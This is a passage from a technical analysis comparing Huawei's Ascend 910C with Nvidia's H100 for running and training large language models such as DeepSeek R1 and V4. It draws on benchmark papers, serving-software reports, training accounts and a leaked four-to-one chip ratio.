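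Memory seems to matter a great deal in this benchmark. When each user has to receive 50 tokens per second, an H100 produces only 74 tokens per second in total. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, produces 982, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*. R1 does not fit on a single server with eight H100s, so an operator has to split it across servers, whereas eight 910Cs can hold it with memory left over. The 910C might therefore compare better with the H100 in a small installation than it did in Huawei's large test, but Zuo and colleagues did not test a small installation.

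By late 2025 the H100 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that the newer GB200 produced 13,386 output tokens per second per GPU with 2,000-token inputs, partly because it used a 4-bit format. The 910C's 2,360 is 18% of that.

### What the tuning was worth

Zuo and colleagues also switched off individual optimizations to see how much each contributed. One splits each batch in two, so that the chip can compute on one half while the other half's data travels between chips. It raised prefill throughput by 23–31% and decode throughput by 6–9%. On H100s, LMSYS gained 27–35% in prefill and about 35% in decode from the same technique. The decode gain was smaller on the 910C because Huawei's faster network left less waiting time to fill. If neither side had used the technique, the 910C would have led in decode,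 with about 1,780 tokens per second to the H100's 1,620.

Multi-token prediction raised the 910C's decode throughput by 6–49%, with the largest gains at small batch sizes. At a batch size of 96, each layer took 44% longer because the chip had to process two tokens per conversation instead of one. But each step produced 1.7 tokens on average, for a net gain of about 18%. Nvidia's chips benefit similarly. LMSYS's *Accelerating SGLang with Multiple Token Prediction* (2025) reports a gain of 14% on 128 H200s with large batches, and up to 60% on 16 H200s with only two requests per GPU. An optimization that helps both chips equally doesn't change the ratio of their performance.

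By June 2025, Huawei's attention kernel was nearly as efficient as DeepSeek's on the H800, and Huawei's INT8 matrix multiplication kernels used 77–83% of a die's peak throughput. Further work on these kernels could therefore improve performance only a little.

These results fit Yuchen Jin's early remark that hand-written kernels would raise the 910C above 60%. To go from 60% to 90%, the chip's throughput relative to the H100 has to rise by half. In decode, overlapping and multi-token prediction together raise throughput by about 29%, if their gains multiply. If the 910C ran without both while the H100 stayed fully tuned, the ratio would drop to 69%. Kernels 15% slower would then bring it down to about 60%. In prefill, removing the overlap alone gives 69–73%.

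However, Zuo and colleagues did not compare hand-written kernels with Huawei's standard ones on the same job, so their paper supports the direction of Jin's remark but doesn't measure how much the kernels contributed. The H100's software was also changing quickly. LMSYS's setup of May 2025 was up to 3.3 times as fast in prefill and 5.2 times as fast in decode as a simpler way of splitting the model across 16 H100s. Someone who compared the chips in February with public software could have used a much slower H100 setup as the baseline, and the 60% figure would be weak evidence of how a well-tuned 910C compares with a well-tuned H100.

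Not every buyer of a 910C could expect Huawei's results. Zuo and colleagues used a serving engine that Huawei and SiliconFlow had optimized together for this machine. Customers who instead use vLLM depend on Huawei's add-on, which replaces large parts of vLLM. In July 2026, Yu found that the add-on still supported only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that the supported features varied by version.

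## Evidence from training and deployment, mid-2025 to 2026

As of December 2026, nobody outside Huawei and its partners appears to have published a test of the 910C and the H100 on the same language model. The closest is still the comparison by Zuo and colleagues of their own 910C results with other people's H100 figures. Later evidence is indirect and comes from tests that omit one of the two chips, training runs on Ascend hardware, and a leaked remark by DeepSeek's founder that probably concerns a newer chip.

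### Tests that come close

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, *InferenceX*, runs the same models on many chips and so could help settle the question, but it has chip pages only for Nvidia and AMD hardware. In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the firm had performance numbers for DeepSeek's V4 model on Huawei chips and planned to compare them with the H200 and B200. They analysed a trace (a record of which operations ran when) from the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. In October, SemiAnalysis published *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, which it said included microbenchmarks of the 950PR, the version with cheaper memory. Both articles are about the 950 rather than the 910C, and the planned comparison doesn't include the H100.

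Academic researchers have compared Ascend chips with an H100, but they used the older 910B and unusual workloads. *AscendFHE* (2026) tests computation on encrypted data, including a run of Llama 3 8B on 128 encrypted tokens. This depends heavily on integer additions, which ordinary inference hardly uses. *NeutronSparse* (2026) tests sparse matrix multiplication and reports that the 910B was on average 1.64 times as efficient as an H100 running Nvidia's own library, with efficiency defined as speed divided by peak TFLOPS. The paper gives peaks of 280 TFLOPS for the 910B and 1,600 for the H100, so the 910B's actual speed was only about 29% of the H100's. The 1,600 figure also looks too high, because the memory bandwidth the paper gives for the H100 matches the PCIe version, for which *AscendFHE* lists 756 TFLOPS in FP16. If 756 is the right peak, the 910B was about 22% less efficient than the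 H100.

Xue and colleagues did test the two-die chip, as did *SMC-AI*, but on scientific computing and against the H800 and A800. Xue and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications ran 25% faster on a 910C die than on a 910B, but matrix-vector products, which are limited by memory bandwidth, gained much less. Single-user decoding in language models consists largely of matrix-vector products, so a 910C die is probably not much faster than a 910B at it.

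The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) covers language models on the 910C but not on the H100. It compares its developers' own serving program, xLLM, with Huawei's MindIE and with vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's add-on for vLLM. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, xLLM's throughput on the 910C was up to 2.2 times that of vLLM-Ascend and up to 1.5 times that of MindIE. On 16 of the older 910Bs running DeepSeek's R1, xLLM's throughput was 12 times that of vLLM-Ascend, which suggests that the add-on barely worked for that model. Developers rarely tune a rival's program as carefully as their own, so the true gaps may be smaller. Even so, a 910C that reached 90% of an H100's performance with the best software would reach only 41% with software 2.2 times slower. The choice of serving program could therefore account for the whole difference between Huawei's result and the 60% figure.

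Yu's field study gives the best picture of what an ordinary customer might get. Yu served DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with parameters and intermediate values in 8-bit integers, on 16 "Ascend 910" devices with 64 GB each. That description fits either sixteen 910Bs or the sixteen dies of eight 910Cs. The software could process up to 128 requests at once, but total throughput peaked at about four parallel streams of requests. At six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, more of them failed, and each stream's throughput was about a fifth of what it had been. (Each stream must have carried many requests, so this does not mean that the system could serve only four users.)

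Yu also found that memory-addressing faults inside the kernels occasionally crashed the service, so a separate program had to check it every 30 seconds and restart it if necessary. The safest setup left out multi-token prediction, which had contributed to Huawei's own decode results. These are rough observations from one installation, with no latency target and no GPU running the same job, so they can't be converted into a percentage of H100 performance. They suggest, however, that many customers would fall well short of Huawei's results.

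### Training on Ascend chips

In February 2025, Tom's Hardware relayed a warning that Chinese chips were unreliable in long training runs. The most direct support came in August 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. According to a later summary by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek could not complete a single run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

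Epoch AI repeats the story in a 2026 report on Huawei's chips, but probably took it from the earlier account rather than a second source. Neither account identifies the Ascend chip DeepSeek used. It is still plausible that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for training, because Blablová and Rahman found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to do the same.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Ryan Cunningham, who writes the newsletter Machine Yearning, cites Huawei's result that a tuned training run of its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors used about 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic. At that rate, a 910C with a peak of 752 TFLOPS would deliver about 226 TFLOPS. An H100 using 40% of its peak on the same model would deliver 396, which would put the 910C at 57%. But the 40% is only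 an example, and Cunningham does not say that the Pangu run used 910Cs. The 30% also leaves out time lost to failures and restarts. For another large Ascend-class cluster, Cunningham assumes that only 40–75% of the elapsed time is spent on useful training.

That other cluster belongs to the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without rolling back to an earlier state. If so, R2's failure does not show that Chinese chips can't handle large training runs. But Meituan also said its chips had less memory than an H800's 80 GB, which rules out the 910C. Cunningham thinks 910B-class chips are the most likely candidate.

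In 2026, a group that includes Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes said it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs. Post-training follows pre-training on trillions of tokens of text, and shapes how the model follows instructions and solves problems. The group said it updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, not just a small added layer. That many chips would have enough memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimizer's records, or about 26 TB here, and 1,000 910Cs have 128 TB. But the announcement didn't include the duration, utilisation or a comparison with Nvidia's chips, so the 910C's training speed can't be calculated from it.

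It is also weak evidence about pre-training, because much of post-training is inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the chips then update the parameters. Cunningham notes that generating the answers takes most of the time. Separate copies of the model can do this independently, so a slow or broken chip delays only its own copy, whereas in pre-training the whole cluster must stay in sync.

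Faults also become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 would have a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. Full-parameter post-training includes some synchronised updates, so the Shenzhen run is modest evidence that the 910C can perform them. It doesn't show that the chip could complete V4-Pro's pre-training, which used more than 32 trillion tokens.

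### The leaked four-to-one ratio

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in a private session, and a transcript leaked. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. The B-series, also called Blackwell, is the generation after the H100 and includes the B200 and B300.

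Unlike the 60% figure, this ratio is attributed to a named person at DeepSeek who ought to know. But Liang mentioned the Ascend 950 series in the same session, so the ratio probably doesn't describe the 910C. Cunningham checked it against estimates for both generations:

| Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | Ascend chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per B-series GPU | Probably the 950 series | Liang's remark |
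| 2.9–3.2 per Blackwell GPU | 910C | Specifications, 16-bit |
| 4.5–5.1 per Blackwell GPU | 950 series | Specifications |
| 2.9–3.3 per GB300, inference | 950DT | Cunningham's model |
| 8–10 per GB300, training | 910C or 950DT | Cunningham's model |

None of these is a measurement of a 910C. The second row is Cunningham's estimate that 16,000 910Cs equal 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell GPUs in "full precision", which here means 16-bit. Anyone can reproduce it from data sheets by multiplying 16,000 chips by 780 TFLOPS each, then dividing by 2,500 TFLOPS for a B300, which gives about 5,000, or by 2,250 for a B200, which gives about 5,500.

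Peak specifications alone do not explain the estimate that the GB300 is 8–10 times as fast as the 910C in training. In 16-bit formats, the GB300's peak is only about 3.2 times the 910C's. If the GB300 trains in FP8, which the 910C lacks, the gap doubles to about 6.4 times. To reach 8–10 times, the GB300 would also have to use its peak 1.25 to 1.6 times as efficiently as the 910C, after communication delays and failures. That is quite plausible, but Cunningham does not break the estimate down this way, and no one has published results from training the same model on both chips.

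The only measurement in Cunningham's inference check is of Nvidia's chips. On *InferenceX*, a rack of 72 GB300 chips processed the equivalent of 79 billion tokens a day, or about 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates from a model that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. By these figures, one GB300 matches 3.7 to 5.7 Ascend chips. Cunningham puts the ratio at three to five, and notes that the Nvidia test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips.

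Converting Cunningham's specification ratio for the 910C into a share of an H100 adds no information beyond the data sheets. A Blackwell GPU has 2.3 to 2.5 times the H100's peak BF16 performance, and multiplying the ratio by that figure gives 78–79%. Blackwell's peak cancels out in this calculation, leaving the 910C's 780 TFLOPS divided by the H100's 989.

Converting Liang's four-to-one ratio between Blackwell and the Huawei chip into H100 terms requires a figure for Blackwell's advantage over the H100, which depends on the job. One conversion gives 57–63%, which appears to match the original claim. However, in the LMSYS tests with 2,000-token prompts, a GB200 using a 4-bit format decoded 4.8 times as many tokens per second as an H100, and that factor would put the Huawei chip at 120% of an H100. Cunningham's training estimate, converted with peak BF16 speeds, gives 25–32%. A sound conversion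 would need measured ratios of the 910C to Blackwell and of Blackwell to the H100, for the same model under the same latency limit, but no such measurement of the 910C against Blackwell exists.

### Huawei's software and the Ascend 950

Epoch AI rates Huawei's newer chip, the 950, at about half an H100, because it performs 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 against the H100's 1,979. For the 910C, Epoch AI has to compare the chip's 16-bit peak with the H100's instead, and its production totals for 2026 imply about 0.79 H100s per 910C. The 910C rates higher than its successor only because the two are rated in different formats. Epoch AI describes its scale as an on-paper comparison and expects Huawei's real performance to be lower, because Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

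It is hard to say how much lower. Epoch AI points out that on a GB300, one serving program produced 9,228 tokens per second per GPU and another only 1,920, at similar per-user speeds. Software can make nearly a fivefold difference on Nvidia's own hardware, so a general judgement that CANN is immature cannot be turned into a percentage.

Shan and colleagues are more positive about CANN. They found that only CANN and CUDA ran DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release in April 2026, and that part of DeepSeek's official service had run on Huawei hardware since then. Only CUDA had run V3 and R1 on the day they were released. In the 950DT's trace, much of the communication and secondary computation overlapped with the main work, as it does in well-tuned Nvidia systems.

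Yu may have had more trouble with a model from the same family because Huawei had prepared for the V4 release on the 950, whereas one of Yu's two jobs added image input and an unusual way of splitting the model across devices. According to Yu, features that work separately often fail in combinations that Huawei has not tested. *MindVL* (2025), which describes training models for text and images on Ascend chips, likewise concludes that simply adapting CUDA-based software sacrifices too much performance, and that Ascend needs its own training framework.

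Some of the 950's progress will not carry over to the 910C, because 910C owners can get better kernels but not the 950's new hardware. According to Epoch AI, the 950 has added hardware for the programming model that CUDA uses, which earlier Ascend chips lacked. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms were happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA and responded faster.

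Better kernels may still improve the 910C's performance. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark for speeding up kernels on the 910C, found large gains on some kernels and little on many others, using a 2026 version of CANN. The large gains fit Yuchen Jin's early remark about hand-written kernels. The kernels that improved little may already have been close to the chip's limit, or the attempts to improve them may have failed.
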